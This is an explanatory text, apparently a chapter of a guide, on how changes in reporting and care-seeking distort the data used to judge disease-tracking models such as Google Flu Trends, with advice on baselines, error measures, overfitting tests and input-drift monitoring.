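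In 2020, news coverage and changed habits both distorted disease counts for months. Lampos, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *Tracking COVID-19 using online search*, note that distancing measures discouraged or prevented people from using health services. This could raise or lower the percentage of visits recorded as influenza-like illness (ILI). If the system does not count phone calls as visits, the percentage falls when people with coughs telephone their doctor and rises when people with bad backs do. This complicates the finding in *United States Influenza Search Patterns Since the Emergence of COVID-19* that flu searches spiked without a matching rise in ILI, because the ILI figures were less reliable than usual.

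### Changed rules and reporting sites

Officials can also change r directly. At the start of the New York outbreak, the city asked hospitals to report every patient with fever and a severe, unexplained respiratory illness. It soon received more calls than its staff and laboratory could handle. From 12 May, hospitals had to report patients outside intensive care only if those patients had already tested positive for influenza A.

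Balter and colleagues counted 996 hospital patients by 7 July and acknowledge that the new rule made this count too low. In published studies, rapid tests detected between 17% and 70% of swine flu cases, which implies a true total between 1,400 and 6,000. A model that predicted 2,500 admissions could therefore have been accurate, even though its prediction was about two and a half times the reported count.

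The set of reporting sites can change too. *Monitoring the Impact of Influenza by Age* reports that the hospitals reporting to New York's emergency department system handled about 65% of the city's emergency visits in 2001–02 and 90% by 2004–05. That growth alone would raise a raw count of visits for a disease by about 38%. The percentage of visits that are for the disease is a safer measure if the hospitals that join see a similar mix of patients to those already reporting.

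### Separating worry from illness

Stoto compares several sources that should be biased in different ways, a method he calls triangulation. If visits surge and other measures do not, the cause is probably a change in people's behaviour.

Laboratory positivity, the share of tested samples that contain the virus, is the most readily available of these measures. In the week ending 2 May 2009, US laboratories tested 30,020 samples for flu, up from 3,911 the week before, and positivity rose from 7.1% to 12.3%. The number of positive samples rose about 13-fold, mostly because testing increased nearly eightfold. At most 4.6% of that week's samples could have contained the new strain. By June, overall positivity was about 40%.

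In France, reports of flu-like illness peaked in the first week of September 2009, but laboratory and clinical data indicate that the pandemic began there in mid-October. Stoto cites researchers who found that many of the September patients had rhinovirus, a common cause of colds. They blamed the September peak on heavy news coverage at the start of the school year.

Positivity corrects for the number of tests but not for who gets tested. If doctors start testing people with mild colds, positivity can fall while infections rise.

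A survey can reach people who never see a doctor. Brooks-Pollock, Tilston and colleagues (2011), in *Using an online survey of healthcare-seeking behaviour to estimate the magnitude*, asked volunteers in England every week whether they had symptoms and whether they had contacted a doctor or helpline. Between July and December 2009, participants completed 20,901 questionnaires, of which 1,522 described flu-like illness. The researchers then estimated

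cases = consultations × share testing positive ÷ share of ill people who seek care.

Officials had used the same approach during the epidemic, but had to guess what share of ill people sought care. They assumed 30% at first, and 50% after the government launched a flu helpline in July. The survey found that the share fell instead, from about 43% at the July peak to 34.5% at the October peak.

The official assumptions distorted the shape of the epidemic. They implied about 3,300 cases for every 1,000 consultations by people with swine flu in early July, and 2,000 in October. The survey's percentages imply about 2,300 and 2,900. Correcting the estimates moved the epidemic's worst week from mid-July to mid-October and raised the total to 1.1 million cases, 40% above the best official estimate. The estimated death rate fell from 26 to 17 per 100,000 cases because the same number of deaths was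 divided by more cases.

The volunteers were not a random sample and included too few older people. The total could plausibly have been anywhere from 860,000 to 1.6 million. The October peak is still more credible than the July one, because 80% of the deaths came in the autumn wave.

New York used random telephone calls instead. Hadler, Konty and colleagues (2010), in *Case Fatality Rates Based on Population Estimates of Influenza-Like Illness*, estimated from two polls of about 1,000 households each that 15.8% of residents had a flu-like illness between 1 May and 19 June 2009. To estimate how many had swine flu, they subtracted a background level of other infections. The result was 7.8% of residents when they based that level on illness in the less affected boroughs, and 12.2% when they based it on emergency visits from earlier years.

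The first figure is probably too low, since some people in the less affected boroughs also had swine flu. The second may be too high, because it counts every emergency visit above the usual number as swine flu, including visits by worried people with colds. A survey that relies on clinic data in one step can have the same bias as that data.

Wastewater testing doesn't depend on c or r, because infected people shed virus into the sewers whether or not they see a doctor. But the amount shed varies between people and strains, and rain dilutes the samples.

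### Correcting a search model for news coverage

Another approach is to include the volume of news in the model. Lampos and colleagues did this for COVID-19 in eight countries, using searches from September 2019 to May 2020. Google had fitted its flu model to past seasons, but COVID-19 had none. Instead, they took 19 symptoms from a British survey of 381 early patients, counted searches for each, and gave more weight to the symptoms that more patients had. They combined these counts with searches that named the disease to produce a daily score, g.

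They assumed that g was the sum of searches by infected people and searches by people who were merely concerned, and called the infected people's share γ. To estimate it, they fitted two forecasting models to the previous 56 days. One predicted the day's score from the scores of the two days before. The other also used the proportion of news articles about COVID-19 on the same day and the two days before. Both then forecast the next day's score, and the researchers compared the errors:

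γ = error with news ÷ error without news.

If the error is 0.10 without news and 0.08 with it, γ is 0.8, and the corrected score is 80% of the original. If news does not improve the forecast, γ is 1 and the score does not change. The researchers averaged γ over seven days to smooth it.

The correction lowered the scores by an average of 16.4% in the two weeks on either side of each country's peak, and by 3.3% at other times. In England, the researchers compared the scores with swab tests from a network of general practices, which included many patients without COVID-19 symptoms. The correction raised the scores' correlation with the share of positive swabs from 0.816 to 0.855.

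That is a modest gain over a few months of weekly data, and correlation does not measure whether the corrected level is right. Another model, which the team trained on confirmed cases in Italy and adapted to England, reached a correlation of 0.954 without news correction. Public health officials in England still found the corrected scores useful enough to include in their weekly reports while testing was restricted to hospital patients.

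The method uses a ratio of two forecast errors to infer how much searching comes from worry rather than illness, and this inference can be wrong in both directions. News coverage grows when infections grow, so it may improve the forecast even if everyone searching is ill, and the correction then removes searches caused by real illness. Conversely, if people have been worried for weeks, the earlier scores already include their searches, so news adds little to the forecast, γ stays near 1, and the correction leaves those searches in the score. The proportion of news articles about the disease also cannot capture alarm that spreads through conversation. Lampos and colleagues acknowledge that some bias may remain and that no definitive record of infections existed to check against.

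### What a moving yardstick does to the verdict on a model

Google's failure in spring 2009 may partly reflect a change in the doctor-visit data used to judge its estimates, since sick people seem to have gone to the doctor more readily then. Cook and colleagues cite figures of 61% for the first wave of the pandemic and 43% for the second, which are almost certainly the shares of ill people who saw a doctor. They describe the figures as shares of outpatient visits, but ILINet's figure never exceeded 8% that year. In the 2006–07 season, the share of ill people who saw a doctor was 42%, according to *Influenza Illness and Hospitalizations Averted by Influenza Vaccination in the United States*.

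ILINet peaked at 2.7% that spring, while Google's original model peaked at 1.5%. An increase in the share of ill people seeking care could explain about two-thirds of that gap. If 61% sought care instead of the usual 42%, ILINet's peak under ordinary habits would have been about 2.7 × 42/61 = 1.9%. This rough calculation ignores changes in other visits, and the two care-seeking percentages come from different surveys, so it shows only that the effect could have been large.

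Worry alone cannot explain the model's error in New York, where flu-like illness peaked at ten times Google's highest estimate. Even if worry had doubled the city's figure, Google's estimate would still have been too low by a factor of five. Telephone polls and confirmed hospital admissions also show that the epidemic was real.

A bias shared by a model and the data used to check it makes the model look more accurate than it is. If alarming news doubles both flu searches and visits to the doctor, a search model will match the clinic counts while both overstate infections. Stoto suspects that something like this happened in autumn 2009, when ILINet and Google Flu Trends both put the peak in the Northeast about two months after the peak in the South. He doubts that a virus that had crossed the world in weeks would take that long to spread up the coast, and he found a similar regional pattern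 in general searches for "swine flu". But laboratory positivity also rose earlier in the South, which suggests that much of the delay was real.

The same problem arises wherever an AI system's outcome data comes from people's reports. Suppose a bank's model catches 600 of the 1,000 frauds committed each month, and customers report half of the 400 it misses. The bank knows of 800 frauds and calculates that the model catches 75% of them. Then the bank adds a button to its app that makes reporting easier, and customers report 90% of the missed frauds. The bank now knows of 960 frauds, and the model's apparent detection rate drops to 62.5%. The model has not changed, and the new figure is closer to the true rate of 60%. A team that saw only the drop might retrain or replace a model that was working as well as before.

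Retraining on distorted outcomes can also build the distortion into the model. An early CDC report on swine flu estimated that children aged 5 to 14 were infected at 14 times the rate of people over 60. Surveys of the general population later suggested that the difference between children and adults was closer to two to one. Stoto argues that because people believed children were in special danger, children were taken to doctors and tested more often than adults. A risk model trained on those confirmed cases would have greatly exaggerated the danger to children, yet it would have appeared accurate when tested on more confirmed cases from the same clinics. Only outcome data collected another way, such as through a household survey or blood tests from a random sample, could have revealed the error.

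## Before launch: set a simple baseline and test for overfitting

A team should decide what will count as failure before its model goes live, because afterwards it can pick the definition that makes the results look good. It should write down five things: the outcome it will score, the measure of error, a simple forecast that the model must beat, the groups it will check separately, and the error at which someone must act. The table shows what this record might have looked like for Google Flu Trends and for an invented hospital model that predicts which patients will be readmitted. The thresholds are illustrative.

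| | Flu estimate | Readmission model |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | ILINet's national percentage, as it stands ten weeks later | Unplanned return to any hospital within 30 days |
| Error measure | Average error in percentage points | Gap between predicted and actual readmissions per 100 patients |
| Baseline | Latest CDC figure available that day | Last year's readmission rate on the patient's ward |
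| Groups | Ten health regions | Age, sex, ward, first language |
| Act when | The season's error exceeds the baseline's, or three estimates in a row are more than a point off | The gap exceeds 2 in any group of at least 500 patients |

The team has to record which version of the outcome data it uses, as well as the source. CDC's figure for a given week takes at least two to three weeks to settle, and Kandula and Shaman note that some revisions come months later. The final figure is better for scoring forecasts, but in any test on past data, the team should give its model only the figures that existed on the day of each forecast. *Twitter improves influenza forecasting* points out that earlier studies had used the revised figures, which forecasters didn't have at the time.

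### The forecast to beat

The naive baseline for flu is to assume that this week's percentage will equal the latest one CDC has published. In March 2009, a month after Google's method appeared in print, Goel remarked in *The Future is Yesterday* that nobody seemed to have compared it with conventional methods. On 22 March, someone could estimate the flu level for 15–21 March from that week's searches. By then, or a few days later, CDC would also have published its figures for the two weeks before 15 March. A model that used only those two figures predicted CDC's eventual number slightly better than the searches did, and combining the figures with the searches was slightly better still.

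A fuller 2010 study by Goel and colleagues was slightly more favorable to Google. According to *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), it found that Google's estimates were not much more accurate than a simple projection from official figures that were typically two weeks old.

By 2013 Google's estimates were clearly worse than such projections. The *Parable* compares mean absolute errors, which are average errors regardless of direction. The error was 0.486 percentage points for Google Flu Trends and 0.311, or 36% less, for a model that used only older CDC figures and the time of year. A model that combined the two, and also adjusted for Google's own recent errors, cut the error by another 25%, to 0.232. The searches therefore contained information that the official figures lacked, but Google's model made poor use of it.

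*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) used an even simpler baseline, which repeated CDC's figure for the previous week and had no parameters to fit. From March 2007 to August 2015, the baseline's mean absolute error was 0.20 points, compared with 0.38 for Google's estimates.

The timing of that comparison slightly favours the baseline. CDC publishes the previous week's figure on a Friday, so the baseline forecast is available only a day before the week it predicts ends, while Google updated its estimate daily. Anyone who needed a number on Tuesday would have had to repeat a figure that was a week older. With CDC's first-release figures instead of the final ones, the baseline still had the lower error, 0.27 against Google's 0.42, but by a smaller margin.

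Developers who want to know whether their model adds anything should make the baseline as strong as they reasonably can. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* does this by assuming that official figures arrive after one week rather than two, so its estimate of any benefit from searches is cautious.

*Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) breaks the same comparison down by season. A ratio above 1 means Google's estimates were worse than repeating the previous week's figure.

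| Period | Baseline's mean absolute error (points) | Google's error ÷ baseline's |
|---|---|---|
| April–December 2009 | 0.425 | 0.78 |
| 2010–11 | 0.259 | 1.26 |
| 2011–12 | 0.135 | 3.28 |
| 2012–13 | 0.325 | 5.03 |
| 2013–14 | 0.212 | 0.89 |
| 2014–15 | 0.295 | 0.77 |

The 2009 ratio is probably too favourable, because Google had fitted its updated model partly to those months. The 2011–12 row is the most useful. Google's average error that year was 0.44 points, more than three times the 0.14 points it would have been from repeating last week's figure. This was a year before Google's errors made the news, and Google had kept its model because it seemed to be performing well. Its error looks small, but flu was mild and changed slowly that winter, so last week's figure was a good forecast.

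### Choosing the error measure and the threshold

The measure should reflect what errors cost. Write p for the estimate, y for the true value and n for the number of weeks. Three common choices are

mean absolute error = (1/n) Σ |p − y|,

root mean square error = √[(1/n) Σ (p − y)²],

mean absolute percentage error = (100/n) Σ |p − y| / y.

Suppose one model is off by 1 point in each of four weeks, and another is exactly right for three weeks and then off by 4. Both have a mean absolute error of 1, but the root mean square error is 1 for the first model and 2 for the second. A hospital that can cope with small errors but not a large one should use the root mean square error. The percentage error counts a one-point miss as 50% when the true figure is 2% and as 12.5% when it is 8%, so it gives most weight to weeks when the true figure is low. None of the three measures shows whether a model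 predicts too high or too low, so a team should also record the average of p − y, which would have revealed Google's long run of overestimates.

A model can seem worth running by one of these measures and not by another. Yang and colleagues tested a model that combined Google's estimate with the CDC's figures for the previous three weeks. From 2009 to 2015, its root mean square error was 9% lower than the naive baseline's and its mean absolute error was 11% lower, but its percentage error was 4% higher. A team that chose its measure after seeing these results could have justified either using the model or rejecting it.

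The simplest rule is to review a model when it loses to the baseline over a whole season, since it then has no obvious reason to keep running. Under that rule, Google would have had to review its model in May 2011 because of the 1.26 ratio, though that case was marginal. Yang's main comparison used revised CDC figures. In Katsikopoulos's data, first-release figures raised the baseline's error by about a third, which would be enough to turn 1.26 into roughly a tie. The following year's ratio of 3.28 would still have been a clear loss, so the review would have come by May 2012 at the latest, before the winter of the largest errors.

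A model can beat its baseline and still do harm, so a team also needs an error limit based on the decision the estimate informs. Suppose a hospital opens an extra ward when flu-like illness reaches 6% of visits, and busy weeks usually reach about 5%. An error of one point is enough to open the ward unnecessarily or leave it closed when patients need it. One point is therefore a sensible limit, and the team should record who acts when the error exceeds it and what they do, such as publishing the baseline forecast instead.

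### Errors in places and groups

A national average can hide large local errors. Kandula and Shaman's figures, which leave out 2012–13, imply a typical error (root mean square) of 0.37 percentage points for the country, 0.32 for New England and 0.85 for Texas and its neighbours. Errors were generally larger for individual states than for their regions, and tended to be largest in states with small and medium-sized populations. Fewer people search in those states, so the model may have had less data.

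Each group needs its own baseline because some groups are harder to predict than others. In the region that includes California, Google's typical error was 0.83 points, but CDC's first-release figures were off by almost exactly as much. In the Southeast, Google's typical error was 0.53 points, while CDC's first figures were off by 0.19. Ranking regions by raw error would have made the model look worse in California's region, although its error relative to CDC's was far larger in the Southeast.

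The team should choose the groups in advance. If it checks 20 independent groups and each has a 5% chance of looking bad by accident, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

### Overfitting by selection

Beating a baseline on past data proves little if the developers chose the model because it fitted that data. Google tested 50 million search queries against flu figures, and with so many candidates, some will match by luck.

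The best match that luck can produce depends on the number of data points. Over n independent points, the chance that one unrelated series correlates with flu more strongly than r is roughly (1 − r²)^((n−2)/2). Among m unrelated series, the best should reach about the value of r for which that chance is 1 in m. Solving for r gives

r ≈ √(1 − m^(−2/(n−2))).

Zhang (2015), in *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection*, proves that when m is large, the best chance correlation is very unlikely to be much above this value. For m = 50 million it gives:

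| Independent points | How Google's data could amount to that many | Best correlation by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,152 | Every week in every region is independent | 0.17 |
| 128 | Weeks are independent, but all nine regions move together | 0.50 |
| 20 | Each of four winters is worth about five independent weeks | 0.93 |

Google had 1,152 data points, but they were worth far fewer independent ones. Flu changes gradually, so a high week usually follows another high week. In Yang's data, each week's national figure had a correlation of 0.96 with the one before. *Assessing Time Series Correlation Significance* (2024) traces the standard correction, the "effective sample size", to the statistician Maurice Bartlett in 1935. If a and b are the correlations of two series with their own previous values, then in the simplest case

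effective n = n × (1 − ab) / (1 + ab).

When a and b are both 0.9, 128 weeks of data are worth about 13 independent weeks. *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022) reports a matching result for the same problem in climate records, where the variance of the estimated correlation is 9.5 times what it would be for independent data. When both are 0.95, the variance is 19.5 times as large as for independent data, and 128 weeks are worth about seven.

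The nine regions add less independent data than their number suggests, because they all have winter at the same time. If their epidemics were unrelated, the effective number of independent observations would be about 121, and the highest correlation expected by chance would be 0.51. If their epidemics were identical, these values would be 13 and 0.98. The true chance correlation is somewhere between 0.51 and 0.98, a range that includes the average correlation of 0.90 that Ginsberg and colleagues report for their finished model over the fitting period.

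The formula is only a rough guide. Zhang's proof assumes independent points and a bell-shaped outcome, and Google ranked queries by an average of 36 correlations rather than by one. Many of the 50 million queries are also variants of each other, so the true m is smaller, but this makes little difference. With 50,000 queries, the figure for 128 points falls only from 0.50 to 0.40. A few more winters of data would have protected against overfitting much better than a shorter list of queries.

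All 45 of the chosen queries concerned flu or related illness, so they were not chosen by luck alone. Of the next 55, 19 were unrelated to flu, and those 19 made up more than half of that group's search volume. The *Parable* states that Google's developers removed such terms, but Ginsberg and colleagues describe an automatic cut-off at 45 and no removal by hand.

Searches about bronchitis and pneumonia had followed flu through every winter in the data, but did not in 2009. That coincidental correlation caused the damage, and anyone who had read the list of 45 queries before launch would have approved of these searches because they looked relevant to flu.

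### Why the held-out winter looked reassuring

Google tested its model on data it had set aside, mostly from the winter of 2007–08, and the correlation was 0.97. Cook and colleagues write that the similarity between this result and the fit to earlier seasons had suggested no overfitting. But the model did better on the new data than on the data used to fit it, where the correlation averaged 0.90. In the mid-Atlantic region, the correlation rose from 0.85 to 0.96. A model rarely does better on new data unless that data is easier to predict. A single winter has one main rise and fall to match, whereas the fitting period had four, which peaked at different times and heights.

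The more serious problem was that flu came in the cold months in every season of Google's data, including the one it held out. A model based on searches for high school basketball, which also rise in winter, would probably have passed the same test. Lazer and colleagues call the first model "part flu detector, part winter detector", and testing it on ordinary winters could not have separated the two.

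Google's successive models still did better than simply repeating the figure from the same week a year earlier. Katsikopoulos and colleagues found that this seasonal baseline has an average error of 0.73 points, nearly twice that of Google's models.

Cook and colleagues argue that Google had no way to test the model on out-of-season flu before any had occurred. They are right that a direct test was impossible, but Google could have run other tests that were harder to pass than predicting one more winter.

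### Harder tests

Rolling-origin evaluation repeatedly tests a model on past data in the way it would be used after launch. The team fits the model to everything up to a certain week, forecasts the next week, scores the forecast, then moves forward and repeats. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) describes one version that keeps all the earlier data at each step and another that drops the oldest. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) recommends keeping all the data when the record is short, as Google's was. Google could have fitted its model to 2003–04 and forecast 2004–05, then fitted it to both and forecast 2005–06, and so on.

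The team has to repeat the whole procedure at each step, including the choice of inputs. If it picks the best 45 queries using all the years and then refits only the final formula, the choice of queries leaks information from the future into the model. Even a careful rolling test covers only conditions that have occurred, so Google's would have included only winter flu.

A team can also hold out the most unusual period instead of the latest. According to Cook and colleagues, the original model's least accurate season before the pandemic was the one beginning in 2003, so holding out that season would have been a harder test than holding out 2007–08. For a hospital model, the most unusual period might be a heatwave or the month when the hospital changed its records software.

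A team can test its selection procedure by running the whole procedure on a placebo outcome, one that the inputs cannot explain, and seeing how well it appears to work. For flu, it could pair each winter's searches with the flu figures from a different winter, which keeps the seasonal shape but breaks the link with actual illness. As an invented example, suppose the best 45 queries reach a correlation of 0.90 with the real figures and 0.80 with the swapped ones. Most of the 0.90 would then be due to the shared seasonal pattern. Google had the data to run this test in 2008.

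The best evidence comes from forecasts made after the team has frozen the model's formula, inputs and code. The team dates and stores every forecast before the outcome is known, then scores it afterward. The weekly estimates that Google sent to CDC in 2007–08 do not meet this standard because they came from preliminary versions that could still change.

The first winter with a fixed model was 2008–09, after the public launch. *Improving the Timeliness of Data on Influenza-like Illnesses using Google Search Data* (Doornik, 2010) shows that the model overestimated flu that November and December, months before the pandemic began. A silent trial that winter, with nobody relying on the results, would have given the first warning of the drop in live accuracy that Olson and colleagues later measured.

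### Scoring the start of an epidemic separately

A baseline that repeats the last figure can't warn of a new outbreak because it always predicts no change, and Flu Trends was built to give early warning. Averaging the errors over several years hides this weakness because little changes in most weeks. Suppose the baseline's error is 0.2 points over a year and the search model's is 0.4, but in the three weeks after an outbreak begins the errors are 0.9 and 0.3. The search model is then more accurate in the only weeks when a forecast would have changed anyone's plans, even though its error over the year is twice as large.

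To fix this, the team can define an onset before launch and score the model's performance around onsets separately. For US flu, an onset might be the first of two consecutive weeks above CDC's national threshold, which was 2.4% of visits in 2008–09. For each onset, the team records how many weeks early or late the model crossed the threshold and how large its errors were over the next month. It also counts how often the model crossed the threshold and no outbreak followed. Without that count, a model that always reads too high would look excellent because it would cross early every time.

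Yang and colleagues also correlated week-to-week changes in the estimate with those in CDC's figure. From 2009 to 2015, the correlation was 0.71 for Google and 0.44 for the naive baseline. Even in 2012–13, it was 0.50 for Google and 0.13 for the baseline. So the objection has substance, because searches did reflect changes that last week's figure could not. But correlation ignores the size of the changes, so it should only supplement the error in points.

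In the one real test with a new virus, a forecast that Doornik built from two-week-old CDC figures and the effects of holidays and seasons still did better than Google's original model. Doornik's forecast missed the jump in late April 2009, as did every other model he examined, and took two weeks to catch up. Google's original model never caught up, because its formula did not use the new official figures. In July and August its average percentage error was about two-thirds, compared with 22% for Doornik's forecast. Google's updated model had an error of 11%, but Google had fitted it to those same weeks.

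There are also baselines that react faster. In a reply to commentators, Katsikopoulos and colleagues proposed one that assumes the latest trend will continue, so that after 2.0% and 2.9% it predicts 3.8%. Doornik took the level from the official data and the change from the searches:

estimate = latest CDC figure + change in Google's estimate since that week.

If CDC reported 2.0% for two weeks ago, and Google's estimate has since risen from 0.9% to 1.4%, adding that 0.5-point rise to CDC's figure gives a new estimate of 2.5%. Doornik applied a version of this method on the log-odds scale to Google's original model, and the average percentage error for July and August 2009 fell to 10%. The original model had tracked changes in flu reasonably well that summer, but its starting level was far too low.

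## Watch the inputs and the systems that produce them

A team can check a model's inputs from the first day, without waiting for outcomes. These checks catch some faults early, but they do not measure accuracy.

### Missing values, ranges and units

The easiest checks catch missing, late or impossible data. For each input, the team counts the blanks, records the age of the newest value and rejects anything outside a permitted range. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI systems after deployment, used missing inputs, late data and unavailable fields as signs that a hospital's workflow had changed.

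The range a check accepts has to be narrow enough to catch a change of units. Suppose a clinic's flu model counts a temperature of at least 100°F as a fever, and a new thermometer starts sending Celsius. A feverish patient's reading arrives as 38.5 instead of 101.3. A check that accepts 90 to 110 rejects it, but one that accepts 0 to 120 lets it through, and the model then treats every patient as having no fever. Missing values can also go unnoticed, because software often fills them in with a typical value before the model runs. The team should count them before that step.

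Text fields are harder to check. *Auto-Validate* (Song, 2021) reports that existing methods gave many false alarms on text in real company data. Its alternative infers a pattern that valid entries follow, such as three letters and four digits, and flags entries that break it.

These checks also protect retraining. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023) points out that a fault in the inputs usually corrupts the held-out test data along with the training data, so a model retrained on faulty data can still pass its test.

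### The population stability index

A value can be possible and still be much more common than it used to be. To detect this, the team groups each input's values into categories, such as age bands, and compares each category's share of recent data with its share of older data.

The population stability index (PSI), which lenders use widely, combines these differences into one number. If p is a category's share of the old data and q is its share of the new data, then

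PSI = Σ (q − p) ln(q/p),

summed over the categories. No term is ever negative, because q − p and ln(q/p) always have the same sign. If no share has changed, the PSI is 0.

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the usual thresholds for PSI, which it attributes to Lewis. A PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and above 0.25 a substantial one. The thresholds vary, and *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper one at 0.2.

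Cook and colleagues published the figures needed to calculate the PSI for Google Flu Trends. They grouped the updated model's searches by subject and gave each group's share of the total before the 2009 pandemic and in each of its two waves. The last two columns show how much each group adds to the PSI when each wave is compared with the years before the pandemic.

| Subject of search | Before | First wave | Second wave | Adds to PSI, first wave | Adds to PSI, second wave |
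|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific flu symptoms | 39% | 28% | 20% | 0.036 | 0.127 |
| General flu symptoms | 30% | 28% | 38% | 0.001 | 0.019 |
| Terms for influenza | 3% | 11% | 8% | 0.104 | 0.049 |
| Symptoms of a complication | 11% | 15% | 15% | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Complications | 6% | 6% | 4% | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Cold and flu remedies | 4% | 3% | 4% | 0.003 | 0.000 |
| **PSI** | | | | **0.16** | **0.22** |

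For example, the calculation for specific symptoms in the first wave is (0.28 − 0.39) × ln(0.28/0.39) = 0.036. Both totals fall between the usual thresholds of 0.1 and 0.25, but the second wave would count as a significant change under the standard in *Metric Hub*.

These totals are approximate because the published shares are rounded and add up to only 89% to 93%. Treating the remainder as one more category would raise the second figure to about 0.23. Two-thirds of the first wave's PSI comes from terms for influenza, which had been only 3% of searches. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that one small category can dominate the index in this way and cause a false alarm. Rounding in the influenza shares alone could put the first wave's total anywhere from 0.13 to 0.19.

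### Drift without lost accuracy

The updated model stayed fairly accurate while its inputs shifted. Cook and colleagues report a typical error of 0.1 percentage points in the first wave and 0.7 in the second, although the model's estimates fell about a quarter short of the excess illness that autumn. A team that replaced the model because of the PSI would have discarded one that worked better than its predecessor.

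The shift did so little harm for two reasons. Google had fitted the model partly to the first wave and the start of the second, so its training data already included the new mix of searches. The formula also adds all the searches together, so a fall in one group does not affect the estimate if a rise in another offsets it, even though the PSI measures the change in the mix.

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* examined X-rays from when COVID-19 emerged and found that a model's performance was a poor indicator of whether its inputs had drifted.

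### Lost accuracy without drift

Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, deliberately created the opposite case. They trained a model on a survey of mental health among technology workers to predict which respondents had sought treatment. The model relied heavily on whether respondents said their condition interfered with their work.

The researchers then built a simulator that generated artificial respondents with the same patterns as the real ones. In 20 steps, they weakened the link between interference with work and treatment until it was half as strong, to represent a workforce that struggled as much as before but increasingly relied on self-help. The model's precision, the share of people it flagged who had sought treatment, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70.

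None of the monitors that didn't use outcomes gave a reliable signal. Tests on the answers about interference with work found no change at any step. A method that checks whether the inputs still vary together as usual never raised an alarm. Another monitor tracked the largest change among all 22 inputs and raised an alarm at 14 of the 21 points tested, including the starting point. But two of those alarms came when precision was still about 0.78 and 0.80, and it raised no alarm at two points where precision had fallen below 0.70.

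Because the researchers designed the simulation so that its inputs would not change, it cannot show how often this happens in practice. Google's original model may be a real example, since nobody could have detected the shortfall in searches in spring 2009 without the clinics' figures.

### False alarms

The customary PSI marks ignore the amount of data, although small samples differ from each other by chance. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, describes a correction that other statisticians derived in 2021. If the old sample has n records, the new one has m, and there are r categories, then

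PSI × nm/(n + m)

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom when nothing has changed. This is a standard distribution with published tables, so a team can look up how large the PSI is likely to get by chance. For six categories and two samples of equal size, the formula gives:

| Records in each sample | Chance of a PSI above 0.1 when nothing has changed | PSI that chance alone exceeds 5% of the time |
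|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42% | 0.22 |
| 200 | 8% | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | Almost zero | 0.022 |
| 100,000 | Almost zero | 0.00022 |

A small clinic that compared 100 patients with 100 earlier ones would get a false alarm in two comparisons out of five. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), which simulated 30-day periods of monitoring, likewise found that the PSI often gave false alarms with fewer than about 200 records.

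Very large samples cause a different problem, because even trivial changes are statistically significant. A search engine with millions of queries would get an alarm every day. The team therefore also needs to set a minimum size of change that it cares about. It can choose this minimum by calculating the PSI for past periods when the model was accurate, which shows how much the inputs normally vary. It should compare the same time of year, such as this January with last January, or seasonal changes will set off the alarm. Some of the shift in Cook's table may be seasonal, since the first wave came in spring and summer.

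The PSI also fails when a category is empty in one of the samples, because the formula then gives infinity. Ba recommends a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which stays finite.

Testing many inputs produces more false alarms, just as checking many groups does. If K inputs are independent and the test on each has a probability α of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − α)^K, or 68% for 22 inputs and α = 5%. A team that ran these 22 tests daily would get about 33 false alarms a month, and its staff would soon stop reading them.

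The Bonferroni correction divides α by K, the number of tests. It greatly reduced false alarms in the 30-day simulations but often missed real changes. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Ba recommends, is less strict. It limits the expected share of alarms that are false, rather than the chance of any false alarm. The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than α × (its rank)/K, and flags the input for that p-value and for every one before it.

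Suppose five inputs have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.20 and 0.60. With α = 5%, Bonferroni compares each with 0.01 and flags one input. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure compares them in order with 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, and flags three.

### Testing the inputs together

Checking inputs one at a time can miss a change in how they combine. Suppose half of a clinic's patients are children and half of all patients have a fever. If at first only the children have fevers and later only the adults do, both shares remain 50%. Tests of each input alone still pass, even though the model now receives data from a very different group of patients.

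A classifier can detect this kind of change. The team takes equal numbers of old and new records, labels each one "old" or "new", and trains the classifier to tell them apart using the same inputs as the main model. The team then tests it on held-out records. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess and will be right about half the time. If it is right on 560 of 1,000 records, that is almost four standard deviations above the 500 expected from guessing, so the two sets almost certainly differ.

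This replaces many tests with one, but the team must retrain the classifier for every new batch of data, as *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (2021) notes. *Failing Loudly* (2018) compared several methods and found that the classifier performed badly with 100 records or fewer, then caught up with the others as the number grew. The best method overall was simpler. It applied single-variable tests to the main model's predicted probabilities, which a team already has.

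Some newer methods try to raise an alarm only when drift is likely to do harm. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes one based on disagreement between models. If several models fit the old data equally well but make different predictions for new patients, the old data was not enough to determine what to predict for those patients, so the predictions are less trustworthy. The method gave few false alarms when drift was harmless, but it could not detect a case like the mental health simulation, because models that all learned the same outdated relationship will continue to agree.

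### Finding changes upstream

Many sudden changes in the inputs start with a decision that somebody made deliberately, such as buying a new machine. The team can often learn of these decisions directly. It first needs an inventory of everything that produces or alters the model's inputs. For the invented hospital model that predicts readmissions, part of it might look like this:

| Input | Who controls it | Change that could matter | How the team finds out |
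|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test results | Hospital laboratory | New analyser, chemicals or units | Notice from the laboratory; the same samples run on both machines |
| Diagnosis codes | Coding department | New edition of the codebook | Published revision date; weekly share of each code |
| Where the patient came from | Supplier of the admissions software | New option in a menu | Release notes; alarm for any value not seen before |
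| Summary of the doctor's notes | Outside language-model provider | Different model under the same name | Fixed version; test notes sent every day |

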